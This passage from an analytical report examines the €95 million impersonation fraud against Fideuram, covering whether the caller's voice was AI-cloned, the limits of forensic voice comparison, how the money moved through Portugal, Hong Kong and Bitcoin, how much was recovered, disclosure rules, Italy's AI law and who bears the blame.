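Sky TG24 writes that the voice seemed credible to Molesini because, according to the reconstruction, the fraudsters had copied it with AI. But investigators may have concluded that the voice was a clone because it convinced him. If so, the cloning claim provides no evidence beyond his recognition of the voice. Sky TG24 mentions no recording or forensic examination.

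The criminal case does not settle the question either. The reported offences include aggravated fraud and impersonation, both of which a human mimic could commit. The Milan judge's freeze on money in Portugal depended on whether the payments were the proceeds of a fraud, not on how the caller had produced his voice.

A human impersonator is a serious alternative to a cloned voice. The caller needed to speak like a senior Italian lawyer and imitate one man for the length of a phone call, to someone already expecting to discuss a deal. He may not have needed to be a good mimic. In Tang and Groh's experiment, 26% of answers about two different real speakers were "same", although none of the speakers was trying to imitate anyone.

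The same experiments give a rough idea of how strongly Molesini's mistake suggests that the voice was cloned. Suppose that, before considering his reaction, a clone and an ordinary human voice were equally likely. Barrington's listeners accepted 83% of clones and 11% of similar-sounding people, so an accepted voice would be a clone about 88% of the time. Tang and Groh's acceptance rates of 59% and 26% give a figure of 69%. Both estimates are probably too high for this case, because fraudsters who relied on a human caller would have picked someone who could imitate the voice.

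Other considerations favour cloning. Convincing mimics of a particular law-firm partner are rare, while Barrington and colleagues note that instant cloning costs as little as $5 a month. Il Post says that cloning a voice is not very difficult. The fraudsters prepared forged papers and more than one false identity, so a cloned voice would have fitted their methods. On balance, cloning is the more likely explanation, mostly because it is cheap and available and because Reuters' sources say it happened, although no one has published direct evidence of it.

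There is also some reason to be cautious about the sources. A costly mistake is easier to forgive if the voice was a perfect copy of a friend's than if it belonged to an impostor who sounded vaguely similar, and the perfect copy makes a better headline. The story could have drifted in that direction without anyone lying, because someone who learns he was deceived by a voice when cloning is common will naturally assume it was a clone.

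The two explanations, AI and a human impersonator, can also overlap. An Italian-speaking accomplice could have spoken and imitated the lawyer's manner while voice-conversion software made the accomplice sound like the lawyer.

### What would settle the question?

An expert could examine a recording of the call, but one may not exist unless Molesini, his phone or the bank made it. Telephone companies normally keep details such as the numbers, time and length of a call, but not the conversation. A voice message on WhatsApp or voicemail would be a useful substitute, but the main accounts do not mention one.

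Even a good recording might not show clearly whether a voice was cloned. When a court needs to know who is speaking, a forensic examiner usually compares the disputed recording with a genuine one and reports a likelihood ratio for the claim that the same person spoke in both. This comparison does not test whether the disputed speech came from a person at all.

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested what happens when the disputed voice is a clone. They worked with two of the three examiners who regularly do this work in the Czech Republic. One examined 20 recordings of four Czech public figures, using the usual tools and knowing that some might be synthetic. The examiner gave the four genuine recordings ratios between 3.1 and 388, all supporting the right speaker. Four clones from a 2022 system all scored below 1, and the examiner flagged each as possibly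 synthetic.

Four clones from a commercial service available in 2024 scored 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002. The first two fell within the range of the genuine recordings, and the examiner did not flag them. One of those two had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the genuine reference. Most people would notice that difference if they heard the recordings side by side, but the examiner evidently attributed it to normal variation.

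The examiners also made mistakes when they listened without the tools. In this separate task, the same examiner correctly accepted all 16 genuine Czech sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 sentences in the fully cloned recordings from the newer system. The second examiner caught all 16 cloned sentences but accepted only 5 of the 16 genuine ones. Neither was highly confident in any wrong answer. Results from two examiners cannot show how often such mistakes happen in real cases, but they show that professional training does not prevent them.

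This weakness of speaker comparison could help investigators at Fideuram. Usually, a high ratio for a clone is dangerous because it seems to prove that an innocent person spoke. Here, Nastasi reportedly had nothing to do with the call, so investigators could rule him out on other grounds. A high ratio would then favour a clone over a mimic, because an imitator can copy a man's accent and pace but would find it much harder to reproduce the acoustic effects of his throat and mouth. A low ratio would be less informative, since it could result from a mimic, a poor clone like the one that scored 0.002, or a bad line.

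*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison, in which an expert considers synthesis alongside the natural explanations whenever it is plausible. Automatic detectors might help, but Malinka and colleagues would use a detector's scores only after testing it on similar recordings. For Fideuram, that would mean Italian speech over the same kind of phone connection, with similar compression and noise. If a laboratory could not run this test, Malinka and colleagues would leave the origin of the voice undecided.

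Even without a recording, Molesini's memory of the call could help show how the voice was faked. An impostor typing answers for software to speak would have left long pauses, and one relying on prepared clips would have struggled with an unexpected question. If the caller chatted easily and answered at once, he was either a human mimic or someone using fast voice conversion. A short delay before every reply would be weak evidence of software, since ordinary calls can lag too.

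The best evidence would probably come from the fraudsters rather than from the call. Investigators would learn more from a cloning account containing Nastasi's voice, a collection of his interviews on a suspect's computer, or an accomplice who admitted making the call than from an expert's opinion of a few minutes of telephone audio.

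## Where did the €95 million go, and how much came back?

According to the most detailed account, Fideuram sent about €52.6 million to companies in Portugal and €42.6 million to a company in Hong Kong. It got all of the Hong Kong money back. The authorities froze €13.1 million of the rest, which was still at a Portuguese bank. About €39.5 million had already been transferred elsewhere, and at least some of it ended up in Bitcoin. Other press reports describe a different route. Their totals also differ, probably mostly because of rounding and loose definitions.

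### Portugal or China?

Williams, citing the Milan court's seizure decree, lists where the 11 transfers went. Monday's payment went to Vertentarticulada, a company with an account at the Portuguese bank Banco BPI. Tuesday's six went to other Portuguese companies. Wednesday's four went to Goldspring, a company with an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. Williams does not report who owned these companies or whether their directors knew where the money came from.

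On these figures, Portugal received 55% of the money and Hong Kong 45%. Reuters, Il Post, il Giornale and Sky TG24 instead report that the transfers went mainly to China and Hong Kong. Reuters had two sources of its own, so the claim is harder to dismiss as one newspaper's mistake.

The Hong Kong bank's name may have caused some of the confusion. It was the Bank of China, which has its headquarters in Beijing, so payments to the Hong Kong account could easily have been reported as payments to "China and Hong Kong". Goldspring also probably received far more than any single Portuguese company. Even so, "mainly" is wrong if Williams's list is accurate. The article is a weak source, but it is the only one that lists amounts, and the other sources also place at least €13 million in Portugal.

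If Williams is right, Fideuram recovered everything it sent to Hong Kong, so all the missing money passed through Portugal. Investigators would then need the Portuguese companies' bank records more than anything from China.

### Beyond Portugal

Zazoom's excerpt of Corriere's second article traces €4 million, about a tenth of the missing money. It passed through accounts in Malta, then Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then a Canadian money-transfer platform, and finally reached two Bitcoin wallets linked to a man under investigation.

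The headlines left out that amount. Zazoom's *Frode da 95 milioni a Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026), which reproduces the opening of another newspaper's story, says the funds in general passed through Malta and the Netherlands before being converted into Bitcoin. The rest of the money may have taken a similar route, but the reports give no evidence of it. Reuters refers only to a network of overseas accounts and names no other countries.

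Williams gives a much smaller figure for the money that reached the suspect, reporting that investigators traced at least $4,260 in converted funds to an account in his name at Stake.com, an online casino. Both figures could be right if about €4 million moved along the route and only a few thousand dollars reached the casino. They differ by a factor of about a thousand, so one could also be a garbled version of the other, although the exact sum and the named casino make a simple misprint less likely.

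Some reports also name the wrong countries for this case. The newspaper La Verità ran an article teaser, under a headline about Molesini, that described the money moving between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) links these four places to a different fraud, in which a manager at another bank reportedly approved about €24 million of payments in May.

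### Who raised the alarm?

Il Giornale and Reuters both report that Fideuram detected the irregularities, and Il Giornale credits the bank's internal controls. According to Williams, Banco BPI told Fideuram on Wednesday 25 February that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's checks then exposed the fraud. These accounts are compatible if the Portuguese bank's warning prompted the checks in Milan. But Fideuram's controls look less impressive in Williams's version, because seven payments had gone out before anyone outside the bank questioned them.

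The four Hong Kong payments, totalling €42.6 million, left on the same day as Banco BPI's warning, but none of the reports gives the times. Fideuram may have sent the money after receiving the warning that morning, or the warning may have arrived in the evening, just early enough to save the money.

European law requires banks such as Banco BPI to monitor their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering and to report suspicions to the authorities. A typical sign is a company that suddenly receives millions from a foreign private bank and then tries to send the money abroad.

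### Asking for the money back

Once a receiving bank has credited a transfer to its customer's account, the sending bank cannot take the money back itself. It can send a *payment recall*, which asks the receiving bank to freeze or return the money.

For each payment, the sending bank transmits a message with the original reference number and the reason for the request, in this case fraud. The receiving bank then checks the account:

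- If it has not yet credited the money, it can usually stop the payment.
- If the money is in the account, it can block it while deciding what to do.
- If the money has gone, the sending bank has to find out where and ask the next bank.

A receiving bank may hesitate to return the money even when it is still in the account. Its customer could be an honest business that has already shipped goods, and could sue if the bank gave the money away on a stranger's word. The bank may therefore ask for the customer's consent, a police complaint, a court order or a promise from the sending bank to cover any loss.

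For ordinary euro transfers within Europe, the banking industry's common rules allow 13 months to request a recall for fraud. The receiving bank has 15 working days to answer but does not have to agree. These rules don't cover Hong Kong, so Fideuram depended on the Bank of China's cooperation. Il Post reports that the bank returned the money immediately.

### Why the first hours matter

A recall works best while the money is still in the account that first received it, so fraudsters try to empty that account quickly.

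According to Williams's figures, Wednesday's transfers came back in full, but only €13.1 million (25%) of the €52.6 million sent on Monday and Tuesday was still at Banco BPI. The fraudsters had moved the rest within about two days. Even a cooperative bank cannot return money that has already left it, so a day or two can make a large difference. Speed may not be the only reason more of Wednesday's money was recovered. The Bank of China may have handled the request better, or the fraudsters may have had less control over the Hong Kong account.

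The time difference may also have helped the recovery. Hong Kong is seven hours ahead of Milan in February, so a payment sent at 3 p.m. would arrive at 10 p.m. local time, and the fraudsters might have had to wait until morning to move such a large sum.

Small frauds follow the same pattern. BusinessOnline's *Da 1.260 euro spariti a conto ripristinato in 40 minuti* (2026) describes a case in Morbegno, Lombardy, where a fake WhatsApp plea for help led to an instant transfer of €1,260. Several banks worked together and restored the account within 40 minutes. Instant transfers arrive in seconds, but banks can still undo one if the recipient hasn't moved the money.

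Recovering the money becomes harder with each transfer. In an invented example, the fraudsters move the money to a new bank every six hours, and each bank takes 12 hours to answer a recall. By the time a bank replies that the money has gone, it has moved twice more. The victim's bank has traced only one transfer in that time, so it falls further behind with each recall. It can only catch up if the fraudsters stop moving the money or someone blocks an account further along the route.

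### The €13 million in Portugal

According to il Giornale, the Milan and Lisbon magistrates who traced the €13 million worked together through Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors from different member states coordinate their cases.

Williams describes the money as "administratively blocked" at Banco BPI, which suggests that the bank or a public authority held it before any judge intervened. Without the block, the fraudsters would have had nearly three months to move the money before the Milan judge signed the seizure decree in May.

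In Italy, a judge can order a preventive seizure at a prosecutor's request after finding signs of a crime and a reason not to leave the property where it is. One such reason is that someone could use the property to make the effects of the crime worse, for example by moving stolen money out of reach. A judge can also seize property that a court could later confiscate. The order does not require a conviction or even a confirmed culprit, but the people it affects can ask another court to review it.

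An Italian judge cannot give orders directly to a Portuguese bank, but the judge's court can send an order with a standard certificate to the authorities in most other EU countries, who must normally enforce it. In urgent cases they have 48 hours to recognise the order and another 48 hours to act on it. This procedure exists for cases like this one, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether the Milan court used it.

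Nobody, including Fideuram, can get the frozen money until a court or another authority decides who should have it. The Portuguese company that held the account could claim it, or another victim could show that some of it was theirs. EU rules allow authorities to return frozen property to a victim before the criminal case ends if nobody disputes the victim's ownership and the court does not need the property as evidence.

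Reuters, Il Post and il Giornale all count the Portuguese money as recovered, but none of them reports that it has reached Fideuram. Il Post's figure of tens of millions from Portugal is probably loose wording, since the other accounts put the sum at about €13 million. On Williams's figures, Fideuram had 45% of its money back, another 14% was frozen, and 41% was missing. The frozen part is fairly safe, because the thieves are unlikely to claim it in court.

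### Requests for judicial assistance

Prosecutors are pursuing the rest through *rogatorie*, formal requests for foreign authorities to provide evidence or freeze property. Il Giornale and Sky TG24 report that Milan prosecutors have sent requests to several countries, but neither outlet names the countries.

An Italian prosecutor cannot make a Canadian payment company open its records. The prosecutor has to send a request to the Canadian authorities, who check that it complies with any treaty and Canadian law before they approach the company. Most EU countries use a faster procedure with each other, the European investigation order, which gives the receiving authority 30 days to accept a request and another 90 days to carry it out.

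The main difficulty is that investigators often have to make their requests one at a time. A Maltese bank's records may show that the money went to Luxembourg, but not where it went next. If Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands each took the full 120 days, investigators would need almost a year before they knew which company to ask about in Canada. Authorities can answer much sooner, and Eurojust can help speed them up, but an account holder can send money through the same countries in a few days.

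### What does cryptocurrency hide?

Il Giornale and Sky TG24 report that at least €36 million of Fideuram's money was converted into cryptocurrency, digital money that people can hold and send without a bank. Il Post writes only that it probably was. The only published money trail that ends in Bitcoin covers €4 million, so the claim about the rest depends on reporters' unnamed sources.

Converting money into Bitcoin takes it out of the banking system. Il Post explains that criminals do this partly to make the money less traceable, but that needs some qualification, because every Bitcoin transaction appears in a public record that anyone can read and nobody can easily alter. The record contains the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving *addresses*, but no names. Addresses are strings of letters and numbers that work somewhat like account numbers. A *wallet* is the software or device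 that holds the secret keys to one or more addresses, and whoever has the keys can spend the coins.

Investigators would therefore try to trace money like Fideuram's in stages:

1. Bank records show which company received the euros and exchanged them for Bitcoin.
2. That company's records show the address to which it sent the coins, and usually which customer asked for them.
3. The public record shows where the coins went next, even if they passed through hundreds of addresses.
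4. If some of them reach a business that identifies its customers, such as an exchange, investigators can ask that business for a name.

In Williams's description of the casino, investigators reportedly used the same logic to get from converted funds to an account in a particular person's name. A name on an account doesn't prove that the person controlled it, because criminals also open accounts with stolen or invented identities.

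Criminals can make this much harder. *Mixing services* pool coins from many people and pay them out to new addresses, which makes it uncertain where any given coins came from. A thief can also exchange Bitcoin for a cryptocurrency that hides addresses and amounts, such as Monero, and then exchange it back. An exchange in a country with lax rules may keep poor records or ignore foreign prosecutors.

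Reuters' sources said the remaining funds "have not been traced", but Corriere's account suggests that investigators have traced some of them, at least as far as the two wallets. "Traced" is ambiguous, because investigators can know which address holds the coins without knowing who controls it.

Even if investigators find both the address and its owner, they may not get the money back. A bank will freeze an account on a court's order, but no company runs the Bitcoin network, so no one can freeze an address. To seize the coins themselves, police need the secret keys, which they might find on a suspect's computer or get from a suspect who cooperates. Otherwise, they can wait for the coins to arrive at an exchange that obeys court orders.

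Il Giornale and Sky TG24 report that prosecutors are trying to reach the cryptocurrency before the fraudsters turn it into cash. Criminals usually need ordinary money to buy a house or a car, and €36 million of Bitcoin is difficult to sell without a large exchange. Selling is therefore risky for the fraudsters, but it may also be the prosecutors' last chance to seize the money. If the fraudsters leave the coins where they are, there may be nothing to intercept for years.

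### How much is missing?

The published totals differ, partly because reporters combined figures from different sources. Reuters reports that €95 million was sent, roughly €53 million was recovered and €36 million is missing, which leaves €6 million unaccounted for. Il Giornale's second article puts the amount recovered at €59 million, as did the headline of Zazoom's *Truffa da 95mln di € a Fideuram* (2026) a day earlier. La Stampa reports a loss of €39.5 million.

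Whale Alert's *Fideuram says impersonation scam moved €95M overseas* (2026), an automated summary of a Crypto News article, puts the amount recovered at about €55 million. The headline cites Fideuram as the source, but the text attributes the recovery figure to the authorities.

| Source | Sent (€m) | Recovered or frozen (€m) | Missing (€m) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 95 | about 53 | 36 | 56% |
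| il Giornale | 95 | 59 | 36 | 62% |
| La Stampa | not given | not given | 39.5 | 58%, using Williams's total |
| Williams | 95.18 | 55.67 | 39.5 | 58% |
| Whale Alert | about 95 | about 55 | 39.5 | 58% |

The recovery rates differ by only six percentage points, and in every version more than half of the money has been returned or frozen. If only money returned to Fideuram counts as recovered, the rate on Williams's figures falls to 45%.

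Williams's more precise amounts can account for the missing €6 million in Reuters' version. Reuters' recovery figure of €53 million looks like the sum of two rounded amounts, €40 million from Hong Kong and €13 million from Portugal, which also appear in Corriere's second article. The precise amounts are €42.565 million and €13.1 million, so rounding would have removed about €2.7 million. Another €3.5 million is the difference between a loss of €36 million and one of €39.5 million. Together these come to about €6.2 million, which is €0.2 million more than the gap because the total was rounded down from €95.18 million to €95 million.

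The €59 million figure probably doesn't come from a separate count, since a reporter could have calculated it by subtracting the €36 million loss from the €95 million total. But Corriere's excerpt describes the €40 million and €13 million as the main recoveries, so smaller ones may have brought the amount recovered to €59 million.

Some reports put the loss at €36 million and others at €39.5 million, and the reason for the difference is less clear. Il Giornale and Sky TG24 both write "at least" €36 million, so the larger figure does not contradict them. The two figures may also measure different things. If €36 million is the amount that investigators believe was converted into cryptocurrency, another €3.5 million could be missing in some other form.

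The €36 million figure could also be more recent. Williams takes the figures from a decree that was in force by May, and authorities could have recovered a further €3.5 million over the summer. However, none of the reports mentions such a recovery. The better estimate is €39.5 million, because it is the only one given with amounts that add up.

The "nearly €100 million" in Fadilpašić's headline most likely rounds up the amount sent, and is about two and a half times what was still missing. Even if Fideuram never got back the money frozen in Portugal, its loss would be about €52.6 million.

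Fideuram's accounts may contain the bank's own estimate of the loss. Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026) reproduces the opening of La Verità's article, which reports that the bank set aside €38 million in its accounts to 30 June 2026, under charges unrelated to ordinary business. The figure a year earlier was zero. Such a *provision* reduces profit now to cover a loss the company expects.

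The amount and timing of the €38 million fit the fraud, but the excerpt does not establish that it was set aside for that. If it was, Fideuram already expected by the end of June to recover the Portuguese money but little or none of the rest. Without the Portuguese money, it would have needed to set aside about €52.6 million. The Whale Alert summary, published on 2 October, still put the missing amount at €39.5 million and mentioned no arrest.

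## Who has been held responsible?

No court has convicted anyone over the Fideuram fraud, and none of the main reports describes the bank disciplining its staff. Molesini resigned 15 days after the last transfers, officially for personal reasons. Milan prosecutors are investigating one foreign national, whose name may be false.

### The chairman's resignation

TechSpot first says that an executive lost his job because of the scam, but later says only that the fraud "might explain" why Molesini left. Fideuram gave no explanation at the time beyond personal reasons, according to Reuters.

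The timing still makes a connection likely. Molesini had been chairman for just over six years, or about 150 periods of 15 days, so a resignation for unrelated reasons had less than a 1% chance of falling in the 15 days after the fraud. If only one chairman in five would resign that quickly because of such a fraud, a connected resignation would be about 30 times as likely as a coincidence. Companies often change their boards in spring, but even if that tripled the chance of a coincidence, the odds would still be about 10 to 1 in favour of a link.

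He also seems to have left early. Intesa Sanpaolo confirmed him as chairman in 2024, and Italian boards usually serve three years, so his term would normally have run until spring 2027.

If the fraud did lead to the chairman's resignation, Intesa may have asked him to go, or he may have decided himself that he ought to resign after sending €95 million to thieves. The official wording doesn't help much, because companies cite personal reasons for illnesses, quarrels and dismissals alike. The phrase could be literally true even if he resigned because of the fraud.

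Neither Reuters nor il Giornale quotes Molesini or names his successor. In April, a month after he left, Intesa Sanpaolo announced that it was strengthening the governance of its wealth-management business, with two new units for digital transformation and international growth. The announcement mentions neither payment controls nor Fideuram's chairman. Lino Mainolfi was still Fideuram's chief executive on 17 August, when Radiocor's *Fideuram* quoted him on the bank's sales figures.

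At least one summary, read literally, accuses Molesini, the former chairman, of taking the €95 million himself. Zazoom uses it to introduce an excerpt from La Verità, and it is almost certainly a garbled paraphrase. The excerpt makes no such accusation, and the headline above it describes him as the person the fraudsters cheated.

### Could the bank still act against him?

Il Giornale writes that, as far as is known, the bank has taken no action against Molesini. Reuters' sources say that neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. These are separate matters, since a bank can sue or discipline someone who has committed no crime.

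Being deceived is not an offence. Prosecutors would have reason to investigate Molesini only if something suggested he knew the request was false, and no report suggests he did.

Civil liability is easier to establish because it doesn't require dishonesty. Under Italian law, a company can sue a director who caused it a loss by failing to take the care that the position and the director's own expertise require. The shareholders, in Fideuram's case Intesa, normally have to approve the claim. The company has five years from the director's departure to bring it, so Intesa could wait until March 2031.

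The bank has reasons not to sue Molesini. Few individuals could repay €39.5 million, although directors' insurance might cover part of it. His lawyers would also ask in open court why the bank's own procedures had let 11 payments through. A quiet resignation suits both sides because it avoids that argument.

Neither Reuters nor il Giornale reports whether the finance director kept the job. Reuters' statement about executives concerns only the criminal investigation.

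### Seven months of silence

The first press report came seven months after the last transfers. Intesa is listed on the Milan stock exchange, so its investors might have expected to hear about the fraud sooner.

Under the main rule, in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a listed company must publish *inside information* as soon as possible. This means precise, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price if it came out. The test is whether a reasonable investor would be likely to use the information in deciding whether to buy or sell. The regulation sets no threshold in euros.

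By that test, the loss was probably too small. Intesa Sanpaolo's *1H26 Results* (2026) gives a net income of €5.6 billion for the first half of the year, or about €31 million a day. The comparison looks like this:

| Amount | Share of Intesa's first-half profit | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| €36 million, the missing sum in the first reports | 0.6% | 28 hours |
| €39.5 million, the missing sum in later reports | 0.7% | 31 hours |
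| €95 million, the total sent | 1.7% | 3 days |

Intesa called the half-year its best ever and raised its full-year forecast to more than €10 billion. An investor who valued the shares on that forecast would hardly have changed the valuation over €36 million. Reuters normally reports sharp moves in a large bank's shares, but its article on the fraud mentions none.

How much a fraud matters to investors depends on the size of the company. FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, lost about €42 million to CEO fraud, close to Fideuram's loss. This turned what would have been an annual operating profit of about €18 million into a loss of about €23 million, so investors plainly needed to know. FACC discovered the fraud on 19 January 2016 and announced it the same day.

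But investors might care about more than the amount. Anyone who learned that a WhatsApp message could move €95 million out of a subsidiary might wonder what else the group's controls would miss. This concern is the best argument for earlier disclosure, but it is hard to base a legal duty on it, because the company would have had to foresee that it would move the share price.

Supervisors probably knew much earlier than the public, because banks must record operational losses, including frauds, and report on them to their supervisors. The European Central Bank, which supervises Intesa directly, keeps such reports confidential, so a supervisor could have been informed even though Reuters and il Giornale carried no public comment from one.

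#### The accounts

The €38 million charge that La Verità found in Fideuram's half-yearly report may be linked to the fraud. The charge was already public when the story broke. According to Zazoom's excerpt, the same report refers to growing operational risks connected with fraud. That wording slightly strengthens the case for a link, though many banks could use it even in a year when they had not been defrauded.

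Accounting rules provide a better argument for connecting the €38 million charge to the fraud. A company has to record a loss in the period when it happens, so the February fraud had to appear somewhere in the accounts to 30 June, unless Fideuram still expected to get the money back. The charge is the first place an accountant would look for it. Zazoom's summary states the connection as fact, but the excerpt does not quote Fideuram saying so.

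The Milan judge's seizure decree took effect in May, so a criminal case existed before the half-year ended, and only the publicity came later. La Verità is therefore wrong to write that the fraud affected the accounts before it became a judicial case.

Fideuram may not have had to explain the charge in detail. Accounting rules require companies to describe unusual items only if they are *material*, or large or important enough to influence readers of the accounts. Auditors often use about 5% of pre-tax profit as a starting point. Mainolfi put the private-banking division's first-half net profit at €868 million (Intesa's own report gives €840 million). €38 million is about 4% of Mainolfi's figure, and would be a smaller share of profit before tax. An item can also be material because of its nature, and a fraud on the chairman could easily qualify.

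#### Who benefited from the silence?

Investigators often ask victims to keep quiet so that suspects don't learn what the police have found. Here the thieves knew almost at once that Fideuram had discovered the fraud, because the money in Hong Kong was returned. But they may not have known which other accounts investigators had traced, and could have learned this from publicity.

Fideuram's silence may have harmed other banks. If it had gone public in March, the manager who reportedly approved €24 million of payments at another bank in May might have been more suspicious. A private warning to other banks would have achieved much the same without embarrassing anyone, but it is unclear from the press reports whether Fideuram gave one.

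### The criminal investigation

Milan prosecutors Barbara Benzi and Alfonso Serritiello are handling the case under a third prosecutor, Eugenio Fusco, according to il Giornale. They have identified one suspect so far and are looking for the rest of the gang.

Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports that this name had been in the register of suspects for months and also appears in the May seizure decree. It adds that the name is foreign and could be fictitious.

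Italian prosecutors must enter a person in this register once there are indications against them. The entry is not a charge, but it starts a time limit on the investigation, normally one year with a possible extension, and gives the person certain rights of defence. When the investigation ends, the prosecutors must either ask for a trial or ask a judge to close the case. No court has found the suspect guilty.

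Most headlines gave too little weight to the warning about a false identity. The published evidence links the suspect to the fraud through accounts and Bitcoin wallets, so the name may belong to a real person whose documents the fraudsters stole, which would make that person another victim.

Even if the name is genuine, its owner may have played only a small part. Gangs often pay people to receive and pass on stolen money, and they may know little about where it came from. None of the reports identifies who wrote to Molesini as Messina or who spoke to him as Nastasi. Identifying them would require evidence beyond bank statements, such as phone records, messages between accomplices or a confession.

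Il Giornale reports that there are two other Milan investigations into bank frauds that used cloned voices, and that prosecutors have so far not connected any of the three cases. Benzi is working on both the Fideuram case and the smaller of the other two, worth about €2 million, so she is well placed to notice if the two share an account or phone number.

#### Which crime?

The reports disagree about the suspected offence. Reuters' source spoke of computer fraud, while the news site Open reported aggravated fraud and impersonation. In Italian law, ordinary fraud (*truffa*) means deceiving a person into an act that causes a loss, while computer fraud (*frode informatica*) means gaining by altering a computer system or interfering with its data. The fraudsters deceived people, and no one has reported that they tampered with Fideuram's systems, so *truffa* fits better.

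The confusion may come from a recent change in the law. Since 2024, fraud committed remotely with digital tools that help hide the offender's identity has carried one to five years in prison, compared with six months to three years for the basic offence. An English speaker could easily describe a fraud by WhatsApp and email as computer fraud.

### Does Italy's AI law change the penalties?

Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 10 October 2025, four months before the fraud. It could lead to a longer sentence, but only if prosecutors prove that the fraudsters used AI.

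The law added a new aggravating circumstance to the criminal code, which can apply to almost any offence. A judge can increase the sentence when the offender used an AI system and one of these conditions holds:

- the system was an insidious means of committing the crime, because of its nature or the way the offender used it;
- its use made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend themselves;
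- its use made the consequences of the crime worse.

Using a cloned voice to persuade a banker to trust a fake lawyer would seem to meet the first condition, and probably the second. The increase can be up to one third, which would raise the five-year maximum for remote fraud to six years and eight months. But judges can offset aggravating circumstances against mitigating ones, so the actual increase could be much smaller or zero.

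How the caller produced the lawyer's voice therefore matters legally, because a human mimic would commit the same fraud but escape the increased penalty. Without a recording, a voice-cloning account or a confession, prosecutors would have to prove the use of AI mainly from Molesini's memory of a phone call, and a defence lawyer could point out that Molesini had believed the voice was real.

Law 132 also created a separate offence, which matters less for a bank fraud than the aggravating circumstance. The offence carries one to five years in prison and covers harming someone by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices without the consent of the person shown or heard. Legislators had sexual and defamatory deepfakes in mind. It is doubtful that playing a voice to one listener on a private call counts as spreading it, and prosecution normally requires a complaint from the victim.

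Italian courts cannot try an invented identity, so prosecutors must first identify a real defendant. The courts can try someone in their absence, but generally only if that person knows about the case.

### Two companies that dismissed their executives

FACC and the Dutch branch of the cinema chain Pathé removed senior executives after CEO frauds. Both cases predate cheap voice cloning, and the fraudsters relied mainly on email.

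Fraudsters posing as FACC's chief executive, Walter Stephan, wrote to an employee in the finance department and asked for money for a secret acquisition. The company sent more than €50 million but stopped about €11 million of it. The supervisory board dismissed the finance chief in February 2016 and Stephan in May. It accused Stephan of seriously breaching his duties, particularly in connection with the fraud.

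The fraudsters used Stephan's name, but he had not received the false emails or ordered the payments. His counterpart in the Fideuram case is therefore Messina rather than Molesini, and nobody has suggested that Messina should resign. FACC's board punished Stephan for what it saw as a failure to run the company properly, and a chief executive can be held responsible for that even if he never saw the messages.

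FACC then sued its former chief executive and finance chief for €10 million, arguing that they had failed to set up adequate controls. A regional court in Ried, Upper Austria, dismissed the claim in 2019. A board can lose confidence in a manager for many reasons, including the need to show shareholders that someone has been held responsible, but to win damages it has to prove that the manager breached a duty and that the breach caused the loss.

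The Pathé case is closer to Fideuram's. In March 2018 the managing director of Pathé's Dutch business received emails that appeared to come from the head of the French parent company. The emails described a confidential purchase of a company in Dubai. She consulted her finance director, and both found the request strange, but they sent a series of payments totalling about €19 million. When the parent company noticed, it dismissed them both but did not accuse either of taking part in the fraud.

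The finance director challenged his dismissal in court in Amsterdam. Dutch law allows an employer to dismiss someone on the spot only for an urgent reason, such as theft or gross neglect. The court decided that his conduct did not justify instant dismissal and ordered Pathé to pay his salary for the months since he was dismissed. But it ended his contract from 1 December 2018 because it accepted that he had missed warning signs and that the two sides could not go on working together.

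Both companies lost in court on the point of law that mattered most to the executives, but neither had to reinstate them. Two cases from two countries are too few to predict what an Italian judge would do, especially since a chairman does not have an ordinary employment contract. They do suggest why Fideuram might prefer a resignation to a dismissal, which the chairman could challenge.

### Should a deceived executive take the blame?

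People who would blame Molesini can point out that he could have called Messina on the number he already had, which would have taken a few minutes and not required him to recognise a cloned voice. Directors earn high pay partly because they are supposed to take more care with large sums than other people. A junior clerk who sent €95 million abroad without checking would probably be fired, and staff would notice if directors were treated more leniently.

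His position also made his mistake more damaging than a clerk's would have been. Finance staff can question an odd request from a stranger, but questioning the chairman is much harder. By passing on the order, Molesini lent it his own authority, so he had a stronger duty than a clerk to question it first.

One argument against blaming him is that the outcome depended partly on luck. Suppose ten chairmen receive the same message and believe it. Nine are in meetings that afternoon and hear from a colleague that there is no deal before they can send the money. The tenth sends it. Only he loses his job and reputation, though all ten made the same error of judgement. A company concerned about carelessness should want to know about the other nine as well, and it won't find them if it looks only at cases where money was lost.

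Most people in the listening experiments accepted good clones as the real speaker, so it would be unfair to punish someone for believing a voice. It is fairer to criticise him for relying on the voice alone, because he could have checked even if he could not have recognised a clone. Much of the disagreement about such cases comes from treating these two mistakes as one.

A more practical objection is that harsh punishment discourages people from reporting their mistakes. Stolen money disappears quickly, and an executive who expects to be dismissed may spend a day hoping he is wrong. On Williams's figures, if the Hong Kong payments had fared no better than the earlier ones, the bank would have lost another €32 million or so, far more than it could plausibly gain by making an example of one chairman.

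The objection supports leniency only towards people who raise the alarm at once, and the published accounts credit Banco BPI or Fideuram's controls with discovering the fraud. Molesini may have helped as soon as he understood what had happened, but no report describes him doing so.

Blaming only the chairman can also obscure other people's responsibility. If he had no authority over payments, somebody in the finance department should have been able to refuse him. If he did have authority, the people who wrote Fideuram's rules had given a chairman the power to send €95 million abroad in three days. Either way, dismissing him would leave the same procedures in place.

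Aviation safety specialists use an approach called *just culture*, under which an organisation should learn from honest mistakes but may punish people who knowingly take unjustified risks. They also ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. At Fideuram, the bank's written rules and Molesini's own doubts therefore matter more than the size of the loss. If the rules required him to confirm such requests and he knowingly skipped that step, he deserves much of the blame. If there was no such rule and he honestly believed he was following an urgent order, most of the blame belongs to those who designed the system.

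The known facts suggest that responsibility was shared. Molesini seems to have missed an easy check and, if Williams is right about the unfamiliar number, at least one strong warning sign. That is a serious lapse for a banker with four decades in finance, and resigning over it would be reasonable. But it would not make him solely responsible for the fraud, since the money left through a department that existed to control payments.

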